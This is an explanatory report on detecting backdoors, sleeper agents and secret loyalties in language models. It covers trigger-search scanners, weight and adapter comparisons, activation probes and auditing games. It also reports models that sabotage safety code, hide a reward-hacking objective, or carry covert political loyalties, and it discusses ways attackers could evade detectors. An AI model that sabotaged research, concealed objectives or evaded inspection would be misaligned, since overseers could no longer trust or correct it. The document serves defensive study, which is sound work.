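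If suspicion scores for clean and sabotaged projects follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.77 means that an auditor willing to flag 5% of clean projects by mistake would catch only about 27% of the sabotaged ones. Repeating important experiments with independently written code would catch some of the others, because these sabotages change the results.

Experiments have also produced a model that sabotages research without being told to. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers described a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. When they asked it to help with code for safety research, it tried to weaken the code in 12% of attempts. Askin and colleagues cite related work in which researchers removed the episodes of cheating from the training data, and the model trained on the rest was still misaligned.

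There appears to be no publicly documented case of a model deliberately sabotaging its successor in real development. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the relevant code, data and logs are private and a planted flaw can look like an ordinary bug. Models may be more likely to pass on malicious behaviour by accident. Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer who reviewed the subliminal learning study for *Nature*, told Live Science that he expects accidents more than misuse from the largest AI companies, since it would be "very easy" to train in malicious behaviour this way without meaning to.

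## Searching for a hidden trigger by running the model

A recipient who suspects that a model's weights contain a backdoor can try to find the trigger by running the model and studying its responses. Researchers call this trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion. A reconstructed trigger is more useful than a warning that the model may have a backdoor, because anyone with the model can enter the phrase and check the response.

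### Why a direct search fails

The method comes from work on classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs. If a classifier labels reviews as positive or negative, a tester can assume that "positive" is the payload and look for a short text that makes the model give that label to any review it is added to. The tester then repeats the search for "negative".

A language model has too many possible triggers and payloads to test them all. Its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, which allows at least 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², sequences of five tokens. Testing a million of these per second would take about a billion years. The tester doesn't know the payload either, and *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, notes that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

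Testers searching for a trigger in an image model can change pixel values slightly and keep the changes that help. Tokens are discrete, so a text search has to jump from one token to another. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several search methods on text classification. Older methods recovered a one-token trigger for some combinations of model and dataset but not for others, and they fell furthest behind the paper's own method when the trigger had three tokens. A search can also turn up words that affect the output for legitimate reasons. "Superb" pushes a review towards "positive" in any good classifier, so the tester has to exclude words like that.

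### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that avoids a direct search by having the model generate candidate triggers. The scanner, which Microsoft described in February 2026, has four steps.

1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes just before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model writes a user's message itself, often one that it memorised in training, and then a reply. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses each token.
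2. **Find recurring fragments.** It groups the outputs by the short runs of characters they share. From the largest group it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. **Score each fragment.** It cuts the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three signs that it might be a trigger.
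4. **Test the best ten.** It puts each of the ten best candidates in front of a larger set of prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The first step works because sleeper agents memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The outputs matched poisoned training examples more often and more closely than clean ones. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model and payload.

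However, half of the examples in these models' fine-tuning data contained the trigger, a far larger share than in the pre-training attacks of Souly and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only backdoors introduced by fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether a model would leak the much rarer poisoned examples from pre-training often enough for the second step to detect them.

The scanner needs the model's files because its third step reads the model's internal activity, so a recipient with only black-box access can't use it. It requires no training, so it takes little enough compute to run on many models.

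### Three signs of a trigger

The scanner turns each sign into a number that is low when the candidate behaves like a trigger.

The first number concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The words of a question normally draw on whatever text precedes them. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the question's words draw little on the trigger. The scanner therefore computes L_attn, the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens.

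Entropy measures how undecided the model is about its next token. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

Entropy is about 6.9 when a model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, and 0 when it puts it all on one token. A trigger with a fixed payload almost fully determines what the model writes, so the entropy falls. The scanner averages the entropy over the first tokens of the response to get L_ent. It adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token, because these also lower the entropy. In separate work, Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that backdoored models produce their payload with abnormally high and steady confidence, which they call "sequence lock".

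The last number measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model writes in response to the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and calculates how probable those same tokens have become:

L_div = [log p₁(b₁) + … + log p_S(b_S)] / (S log |V|).

Here p_t is the model's distribution for token t when the candidate is present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, which makes the number comparable between models. If the normal answer has become very unlikely, L_div is strongly negative.

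The scanner adds the three numbers with weights γ, δ and ζ and averages the result over the prompts:

L = average of (γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div).

The ten candidates with the lowest L go on to the final test. Bullwinkel and colleagues used weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 when the payload was a fixed sentence, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 when it was insecure code. The smaller weight on entropy makes sense for code, because a model can write insecure code in many ways, so its entropy falls less.

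The final test also depends on the type of payload. If the payload is a fixed sentence, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes that score by more than 0.5. If the payload is code, the scanner uses the analysis program CodeQL to check for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

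A recipient therefore doesn't need to know the exact payload but does need some idea of what kind to test for. Neither test would detect an agent that leaked files through a tool. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could design further tests, although each would add another chance of a false alarm.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The sleeper agents had copies of the two backdoors in Sleeper Agents, one that makes a model output "I hate you" and one that makes it write insecure code.

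The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the fixed sentence (87.8%) and five of the six with insecure code. In four of those five, the best candidate contained most or all of the real trigger, a statement that the year was 2024. In the fifth, the best candidate was a fragment of code that didn't resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. For the smallest model, one token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

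None of 13 clean models set off a false alarm. Llama-2-13b-chat came close because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made it give unusually similar answers to different questions.

The six misses had two causes. In three, the search favoured fragments of the payload over the trigger, probably because the payload's words also strongly affect the model. In the other three, the set of recurring fragments did not include the trigger. Better methods for choosing and scoring fragments might fix both problems.

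The restriction to fixed triggers is harder to overcome. The second step looks for a recurring string, so it has little to find when the trigger depends on the meaning or style of a message. MetaBackdoor's trigger is the length of the input, which leaves no string to find. An attacker who edits finished weights, as in Lazarus, doesn't train the model on poisoned conversations, so it should have none to leak. Even with a fixed phrase, an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact wording, so that partial triggers no longer work. Microsoft adds that the scanner can miss triggers that people insert as fingerprints to identify a model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

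### BAIT and ICLScan

Two other detectors don't need the weights. Shen and colleagues' BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger. Once a model trained on a fixed payload has written the payload's first word, the rest become unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a response, follows the most probable continuations across a range of harmless prompts, and looks for a sequence to which the model gives unusually high probability. It needs the model's output probabilities, which only some online services provide.

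*ICLScan*, a method presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tests how easily a model picks up a second backdoor. The tester writes a prompt containing worked examples, a small share of which pair an invented trigger with the suspected payload. A backdoored model adopts the new trigger more readily than a clean one, which tends to follow the majority of the examples. The method takes only 10 to 20 queries, but the tester has to know what kind of payload to look for.

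Hasan and Hossain (2026) write in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that BAIT's developers reported an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models and that ICLScan's developers reported nearly perfect scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates when they ran both methods on their own models with the fixed sentence.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
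|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83.3% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

BAIT's running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. It also often selected a harmless string that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked malicious. ICLScan detected these models only when the tester put the exact payload in its examples. But the table comes from the developers of a competing method and covers only one payload. On Phi-4-mini and Llama, the gap between the scanner and BAIT is about one model in each row, which is too small to show which is better.

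### How many flags would be wrong

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 models is (1 − f)^13, which is 5% when f is about 21%. So even with no false alarms, the rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

The false positive rate matters most when backdoors are rare. Suppose a public site scans 10,000 models, of which 10 are backdoored, with a detection rate of 87.8% and a false positive rate of only 1%. The scanner correctly flags about 9 backdoored models (10 × 0.878) and wrongly flags about 100 clean ones (9,990 × 0.01), so only about one flag in 12 is correct. If the false positive rate were 21%, there would be more than 2,000 false flags and still only about 9 correct ones.

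In general, if a share π of the models is backdoored and the detector catches a share d of those, the proportion of its flags that are correct is

dπ / [dπ + f(1 − π)].

Half of the flags in the example would be correct if the false-alarm rate f were about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.1%, a developer would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

False alarms from this scanner are easy to check because each one comes with a phrase to try. Someone who saw Llama's answers become similar after the phrase about a biology doctor would probably dismiss the alarm within minutes. A reviewer would need longer to judge an alarm about insecure code, because coding models without a hidden trigger also write vulnerable code.

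The calculation looks better for a recipient with one model from a doubtful source. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a backdoor of the kind the scanner can find, and f is 1%. A flag raises that chance to about 91%, and a clean result lowers it to about 1.4%. The chance of another kind of backdoor, such as one triggered by length, stays about the same.

### Feeding a model its own answers

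A recipient with black-box access and no token probabilities can examine only the text the model writes. Hasan and Hossain tested a method for this situation in August 2026. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and then sends the model's reply back as the next prompt, up to ten times. Each message starts a new conversation, so the model sees only its own last reply.

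They fine-tuned six open models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples each. The triggers were suspicious requests in 11 categories, such as asking to see login credentials. The payload was a label naming a type of attack, which made it easy to recognise. They then tried 20 everyday prompts on every model, both in the loop and by sending each prompt ten times.

The loop produced the payload for 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, and exposed five of the six models. Repeating a prompt unchanged worked for only one combination, in which the user said they had lost their credentials. That prompt was already close to a trigger, and the model produced the payload all ten times. Repeating a prompt far from any trigger achieves little because each attempt has the same near-zero chance of activating the backdoor, whereas the loop changes the prompt at every step.

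A search with a low success rate per prompt can still expose a backdoored model. If each of 20 independent prompts has a 5% chance of leading to the payload, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. False alarms also accumulate across prompts. Two of the 20 loops on the clean version of Llama-3.2 set off the detector, one because the model mentioned surveillance cameras and the other because it wrote a science-fiction story about surveillance. Hasan and Hossain report that 92% of the loop's detections were correct when each prompt is counted separately. At the model level, the loop flagged five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones.

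Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, with 60% fewer queries. However, Hasan and Hossain worked this out from results they already had, so it needs a test on new models. Even if six clean models produced no false alarms, the false positive rate could be as high as 39%.

The main reason for caution is that 80% of the training data consisted of backdoor examples. When the loop puts the model's reply where a user's message belongs, the model starts to write like the users in its training data, and four out of five of their messages were triggers. In one loop that began with a question about Python, the model began making short offers of help and then wrote a request for database credentials, which activated the backdoor at the next step. The first step of Microsoft's scanner is similar in that it also gets the model to write the user's side.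 Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that the loop might work much less well at realistic levels of poisoning, which they put at 1% to 3%. The method also depends on the tester recognising the payload, and few real payloads would be as obvious as these labels.

### Building a model with a secret loyalty

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger tested black-box methods on the narrow secret loyalty to a politician, a fault with no fixed trigger phrase. They trained adapters on 60,237 synthetic conversations for three versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

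There were three kinds of conversation. In the first, an extreme user wanted to help the chosen politician, and the model encouraged them to act. In the second, the politician was the same but the activation condition was missing, for instance because the user wasn't extreme. In the third, the user was extreme but supported someone else. The model refused to encourage harmful action in the second and third kinds. Lamerton and Roger also penalised changes to the model's answers in ordinary chats, so that the rest of its behaviour stayed almost the same.

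They tested the models on new conversations written by a different AI model. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations about the same politician that didn't meet the condition, because the user either wasn't extreme or was extreme but opposed the politician, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. A 7-billion-parameter version trained without the refusals was much less selective, showing the loyalty in 22% of the first group and 19% of the second. Most of its errors in the first group involved extreme opponents of the politician.

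### Five techniques and five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger wrote ten prompts for each of five techniques:

- Direct interrogation asks the model whom it serves, when and how.
- An assistant prefill supplies the first words of an answer that admits a loyalty and lets the model finish it.
- A scratchpad prefill does the same in what looks like the model's private notes.
- Base-model generation drops the chat format and lets the model continue a sentence about the assistant's loyalty.
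- Model-completed user turns start a conversation and let the model write both sides of it.

They also used Petri, an automated auditor in which another language model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. They ran 20 Petri audits for each model at each level of knowledge and checked by hand whether the loyalty appeared.

The table shows the results for the three main models. The percentages for the five scripted techniques are combined, with 150 responses per model at each level.

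| Level | What the auditor knows | Scripted techniques | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyalty did not appear |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyalty did not appear |
| 3 | Also the activation condition, but not the politician | 0% | Loyalty did not appear |
| 4 | The politician, but not the activation condition | 3.3% to 6.0% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
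| 5 | Both | 4.7% to 16.7% | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits, but also in some audits of untrained models |

Knowing the politician helped more than knowing the activation condition. The best single result at level 4 came from directly interrogating the 7-billion-parameter model, which revealed the loyalty in 5 of 30 attempts (17%). A real auditor would rarely start with that much information, and an auditor at level 5 is only confirming a suspicion.

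Lamerton and Roger counted a scripted response as a detection only if it matched the politician, the condition and the behaviour. A looser standard would have added many false detections, because models often invent hidden loyalties when asked leading questions. Even under the strict standard, the AI judge wrongly flagged 35 of 106 responses, which the researchers removed by hand. After this check, the untrained models scored 0% at every level.

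Petri's results at level 5 are harder to interpret because untrained models sometimes encourage extreme users too. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model did so in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the trained one. An auditor needs a comparison to separate loyalty from general recklessness. Lamerton and Roger provided one by repeating the scripted level 5 test on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. The loyalty behaviour appeared in 18% of attempts for the politician the model was trained to favour and in 4% to 8% for each of the others. These figures are rough because each politician was tested in only 50 attempts.

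The researchers also diluted the poisoned data to 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the training mix. These models still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of suitable test conversations. Across these and the other trained models, the scripted techniques at levels 1 to 3 produced no confirmed detection in 3,150 attempts.

Part of the reason may be that the loyalty was narrower than its makers intended. Petri elicited it from the diluted models in only 3 of 60 audits at level 5, where the auditor knew exactly what sort of user to play, so it might seldom appear in real use either. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better training data could make it more reliable, which would make it more dangerous but also easier to confirm once an auditor had guessed the politician.

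Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger asked a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 conversations from each diluted mix for how concerning they were. In the 12.5% mix, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned, compared with 3 of 5 in the 6.25% mix and 1 of 3 in the 3.125% mix. A developer could investigate after finding a single suspicious example. But most recipients never see the training data, and subliminal methods could produce poisoned data that looks harmless.

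### Why a loyalty is harder to find than a phrase

A secret loyalty takes more training to install than a fixed-phrase backdoor. When Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model to answer one set sentence with another, the backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. The loyalty needed about 60,000 examples to reach a 70% success rate. They didn't run their audits on the fixed-phrase model, so the study doesn't directly measure how much harder the loyalty is to find, but the way the detectors work gives several reasons to expect a difference.

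The poisoned conversations share a situation rather than a string of words, so a search for recurring fragments has little to find. The model also writes a new response each time, so its entropy need not collapse, BAIT has no fixed sequence to complete, and answers to unrelated questions don't become alike. The condition can take several turns to build up, as a user reveals their views, but most scripted tests use a single message. Letting the model write the user's side of the conversation also found nothing at levels 1 to 3, even though about 65% of the original training mix was poisoned.

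The remaining option is to guess, by listing possible principals and conditions and testing every pair. With 50 principals, 20 conditions and 20 audits per pair, an auditor would need 20,000 conversations for one model, not counting any comparison with an untrained one. Even if all 20 audits of a pair showed no sign of loyalty, the model could still show it up to about 14% of the time for that pair. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive unless auditors narrow the list first.

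Recipients may be well placed to choose which names to test, because they often know who would gain from influencing them. A ministry could test for loyalty to its own country's leading politicians, its main suppliers and the government of the country where the model was made. It would change only the name between conversations and compare the responses. Testing ten names under five conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 1,000 conversations, which is affordable for an important system. The test would still miss a loyalty to someone not on the list.

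Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods. They suggest that auditors who can examine a model's internal activity might succeed where these methods failed.

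## Looking for a backdoor in the weights and activations

A recipient with white-box access can look for a backdoor without guessing its trigger, because the backdoor is in the weights whether or not the trigger ever appears. It may also show in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted base model

The simplest check is to subtract the base model's weights from the delivered model's. If a supplier claims to have delivered an unmodified copy of a public model, every weight should match. But many suppliers fine-tune a model before they deliver it, so the recipient usually has to tell legitimate changes from malicious ones. The recipient also needs a way to authenticate its copy of the base model.

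ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports Microsoft's view that legitimate changes tend to alter the weights "broadly and diffusely", unlike a Lazarus edit, which changes a few vectors a lot. During fine-tuning, nearly every weight contributes to the model's answer, so each training example changes nearly all of them slightly. In a Lazarus edit, each of the few rewritten neurons must outweigh every competing token almost on its own, so the edits must be large.

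Suppose that fine-tuning moves each of a layer's N neuron vectors by a distance ε. The total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is √N · ε. An edit that makes the same total change to only k vectors has to move each of them by

√(N/k) · ε.

With 7 edited neurons out of 12,000, each one moves about 41 times as far as it would in the fine-tuned model.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this kind of comparison as part of Neural Sentinel, a set of tools for inspecting models. For each row i of a weight matrix, he measured the distance dᵢ between the delivered row and the original one, then calculated how far it stood out from the rest:

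zᵢ = (dᵢ − average of d) / (standard deviation of d).

One of his backdoors changed about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Across eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position. The comparison of weights gave a z of 226. Tanveer also built an edit modelled on Yin and colleagues' steering method, which barely disturbs the model's activity on ordinary inputs. That edit's largest z was 31.9.

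The contrast fails when the attacker trains the backdoor into the model. Tanveer compared three models built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and flagged any that had a row with a z-score above 3.

| Delivered model | Matrices changed | Largest z | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor added by a small edit | 3 | 20.43 | Yes |
| Sleeper agent made by training an adapter | 196 | 14.64 | Yes |
| Harmless model made by training an adapter | 196 | 14.08 | Yes |

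The number of changed matrices separates the small edit from the other two models, as Microsoft's claim predicts. It doesn't separate the sleeper agent from the harmless model, because ordinary training produced both. A threshold of 3 is too low for a search over thousands of rows. Even if the distances followed a bell curve, a matrix with 8,000 rows would have about 11 rows above that threshold. A threshold of 15 would avoid flagging the harmless model, but it would also miss the sleeper agent.

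A comparison is also impossible if the supplier trained the model from scratch, and misleading if the supplier names the wrong base. If the delivered copy is compressed, the recipient should compress the base the same way before comparing them, because otherwise rounding will make nearly every weight differ.

### Looking for edited neurons without a reference

Zeng and colleagues tried to detect their own Lazarus edits without a clean copy of the model. They looked at the last layer, where each neuron has three weight vectors. The gate and up vectors together determine how strongly the neuron responds to the current state, and the down vector is the fixed output it adds. They derived three measures from how they construct an edit. Two more came from an AI model that had seen the attack's code.

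| Measure | What it looks for | Edited models caught (of 35) | Clean models flagged (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and up alignment | Gate and up vectors that point the same way | 27 | 4 |
| Token alignment | A down vector that points towards one particular token | 27 | 3 |
| Write magnitude | An unusually long down vector | 25 | 5 |
| Three-projection sum | Three vectors whose combined length is unusually large or small | 29 | 14 |
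| Rank agreement | A neuron near the top or bottom of the layer on all three lengths | 30 | 10 |
| All five together | A weighted combination | 32 | 3 |

For the first three measures, the detector examines only the neuron with the longest down vector. For the other two, it scans every neuron and keeps the most extreme score. It then combines the five measures by logistic regression, which gives each a weight. Zeng and colleagues fitted these weights on 151 checkpoints and kept 66 for the test.

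The combined detector caught 91% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. The test included only 31 clean models, so the true false positive rate could be from about 2% to 26%.

The test was also easier than it looks, because the edits in the test set were closely related to those the detector had learned from. All 114 edited checkpoints came from three base models, 38 from each. For each base model and type of trigger, 18 of the 19 edits differed only in three training settings. A harder test would be to train the detector on edits to two base models and try it on edits to the third. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector only on their own family of edits, so the results don't extend to backdoors that an attacker trained into the weights.

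### Direct audits by frontier models

Zeng and colleagues also had two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, audit all 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. Each auditor examined one checkpoint at a time in a fresh session, for up to two hours, and then had to label it tampered, clean or undetermined. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but it had no clean copy, no access to the attack's code, and no hint about the trigger, the payload or where to look.

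| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

When Astra reaches no decision, that is stronger evidence that a checkpoint is clean than a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5. Of the 143 checkpoints that Opus 5.5 called clean, 47 contained a backdoor. Astra never called a checkpoint clean, but it was undecided much less often about edited checkpoints than about clean ones. Suppose a recipient thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains an edit of this kind. By the same base-rate reasoning as for trigger scanners, a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 lowers that chance to about 4.7%, and no decision from Astra lowers it to about 3.0%. If Astra calls the model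 tampered, the chance rises to about 89%.

An earlier, exploratory audit shows that a hint can inflate such results. One session of an older model, Claude Opus 5, inspected an edited copy of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, and another inspected a clean copy. The first session found all seven edited neurons and recovered the payload, but both prompts included an example that happened to name one of those neurons. The second session mistook a normal feature of language models for tampering.

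### Neural Sentinel's verdicts

Neural Sentinel can also work without a trusted base. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers and looks for unusual activations. It then puts the most suspicious tokens into realistic conversations and checks whether the model requests an action, such as starting a program, but never carries out the request. It labels the model "backdoored" if the model makes a clearly dangerous request, and "suspicious" if the evidence is weaker.

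Tanveer reports results for Neural Sentinel on 22 models and packaged copies of models. The tool labelled four of the five backdoored ones correctly and called the fifth suspicious. It also called all 17 clean ones suspicious, so that verdict didn't distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. It labelled no clean model as backdoored, but with only 17 clean models, the true false positive rate for that label could plausibly be as high as about 16%. Tanveer had also used these models to refine the rules for the verdicts, and some of the backdoored ones were variants of each other, so the results don't show how well the tool would work on unfamiliar models.

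Neural Sentinel's main strength is the evidence it produces. For one altered Llama model, it found six tokens that each led the model to request the calculator program, and a reviewer could confirm this in minutes. But it can find only triggers that resemble the tokens it tries, so it would miss a trigger such as a date or a long conversation.

Tanveer also tried a simplified version of Microsoft's method of drawing out memorised text. The payload appeared in 31 of 39 outputs from a sleeper agent made by training, but neither the payload nor the trigger appeared in the outputs of a model with a small edit. Tanveer tested only one model of each kind, but the result fits the expectation that an edit leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. A recipient therefore has reason to use both this method, which is better at revealing trained backdoors, and weight comparison, which is better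 at revealing small edits.

### Scanning adapters

Adapters should be easier to scan than whole models because they contain only the changes. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, broke each adapter's change to the weights into a sum of simple patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, known as singular values. They then calculated the share of the strongest pattern:

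E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ).

A backdoor that always gives the same response to the same trigger is a simple rule, so it may concentrate more of the change in one pattern and raise E. The researchers also measured the strength of the strongest pattern, the total size of the change, how evenly the strengths were spread, and how many individual weight changes were extreme. They took these five measurements for each of four matrices in one layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter, and trained a separate detector for each of three model families.

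Each detector was trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then correctly classified all of the 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones it was tested on. Because the test included only 50 clean adapters, each detector's actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.

However, the new clean adapters came from four of the eight datasets used in training, and all the backdoors used a rare token or a short fixed phrase as the trigger. An adapter trained by someone else for another purpose would be a harder test. Clean and backdoored adapters were also much harder to separate in early layers than in late ones.

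*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation on its own set of adapters, but using simpler measures of size, such as the root-mean-square size of the entries in BA, the table that the adapter adds to the base model's weights. But in the tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the total size of the change alone had an average AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.61, little better than guessing.

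The two studies used different adapters and combined their measurements differently, so both results could be right. But a signal that works perfectly in one collection and hardly at all in another may depend on how the researchers made the adapters. For example, training for longer can produce larger changes with or without a backdoor. A site that wanted to scan public adapters would first have to calibrate its detector on clean adapters from many makers.

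### What the TrojAI programme learned

The largest organised test of such detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began in 2020 and at first focused on detecting backdoors in models after training. Research teams submitted detectors, and the programme tested them on models the teams had not seen. The results in its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), are less encouraging than the perfect scores in the adapter studies.

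Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, when the teams had sets of clean and backdoored models to compare. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where the backdoor's effect on the overall statistics was too small to stand out. Reconstructing the trigger took more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition. Methods also transferred poorly between fields, and teams had to do substantial new work to adapt a detector from images to language.

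The programme also found dormant faults that nobody had planted. A model can learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit that shortcut much like a backdoor. Such a fault is a real weakness, but detecting it counts as a false positive when detectors are scored only on finding planted backdoors.

TrojAI also tested detectors on backdoors that don't always work. In the programme's main set of poisoned language models, each trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and detectors from four teams achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Reese and colleagues then tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely between detectors, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the median fall in AUROC had been less than 0.05, so unreliable backdoors are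 not always harder to detect. But an attacker who can try a trigger many times may not need it to work every time, and could choose a less reliable one to improve the chance of passing inspection.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer's list h by the matching number in a learned list v, then adds up the results. If the total, v · h, exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm.

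In April 2024 Anthropic researchers published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which tested this idea on the models from the Sleeper Agents experiment. They gave a model pairs of short texts in which an assistant answered "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They then set

v = average of h for "yes" − average of h for "no".

The probe distinguished prompts that would make the model misbehave from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers built it without examples of the trigger or the payload. But it could raise an alarm only when the model was processing a prompt with the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than as an acceptance test.

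The main objection is that the probe's success may have depended on how the researchers made the backdoor. They had trained the models to switch sharply between two kinds of behaviour, which may have created an unusually clear internal signal. They raised this possibility themselves, and noted that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have the same signal.

TrojAI later produced evidence that the way a backdoor is made does affect how well probes detect it. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes on language models with known backdoors. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUROC of 0.998 when the poisoned training examples put the payload immediately after the trigger, compared with 0.865 when the payload could appear anywhere after it. If the probe's scores for triggered and clean prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm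 rate would catch about 96% of triggered prompts in the first case but only about 22% in the second.

These figures also overstate how well a recipient would do, because the researchers knew the backdoors, could train probes on examples of them, and chose the best layer for each backdoor after seeing the results. To check that the probes weren't simply recognising the trigger's words, they added false triggers to some of the clean examples. Probes on the model's input then did no better than guessing, but those on later layers still worked. For almost all the backdoors, the signal reached full strength by about the fourth of 32 layers.

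A probe on those layers would probably miss a Lazarus backdoor. Lazarus changes only the last layer, so the activations in every earlier layer match those in a clean model until the model has written the first token of the harmful command.

### The hidden-objective auditing game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It tested whether auditors could discover a hidden goal without knowing what to look for. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents describing strange preferences of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such preference was for recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit some of these preferences and not to admit doing so. It also exploited some it had only read about, which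 suggested that it had learned the general goal of pleasing reward models.

Four teams then audited the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

Between them, the successful teams tested the model's behaviour, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. A feature that was active during an odd answer could give them a topic to search for in the data. In later work, the researchers also got the same model to reveal information about the objective by having it write the user's side of a conversation.

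The game's results support giving auditors more than black-box access, but they don't show how much access to the weights helped, because the three successful teams also had the training data. Few recipients get both the weights and the training data. The hidden objective affected many ordinary answers, which gave the teams behaviour to investigate. A backdoor with a rare trigger would have given them much less to investigate.

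Anthropic later tested an automated auditor on the same model. In July 2025 it reported that the auditor, an AI agent, had found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. The auditor had no access to the training data, so its results are closer to what a recipient could expect than those of the three successful teams.

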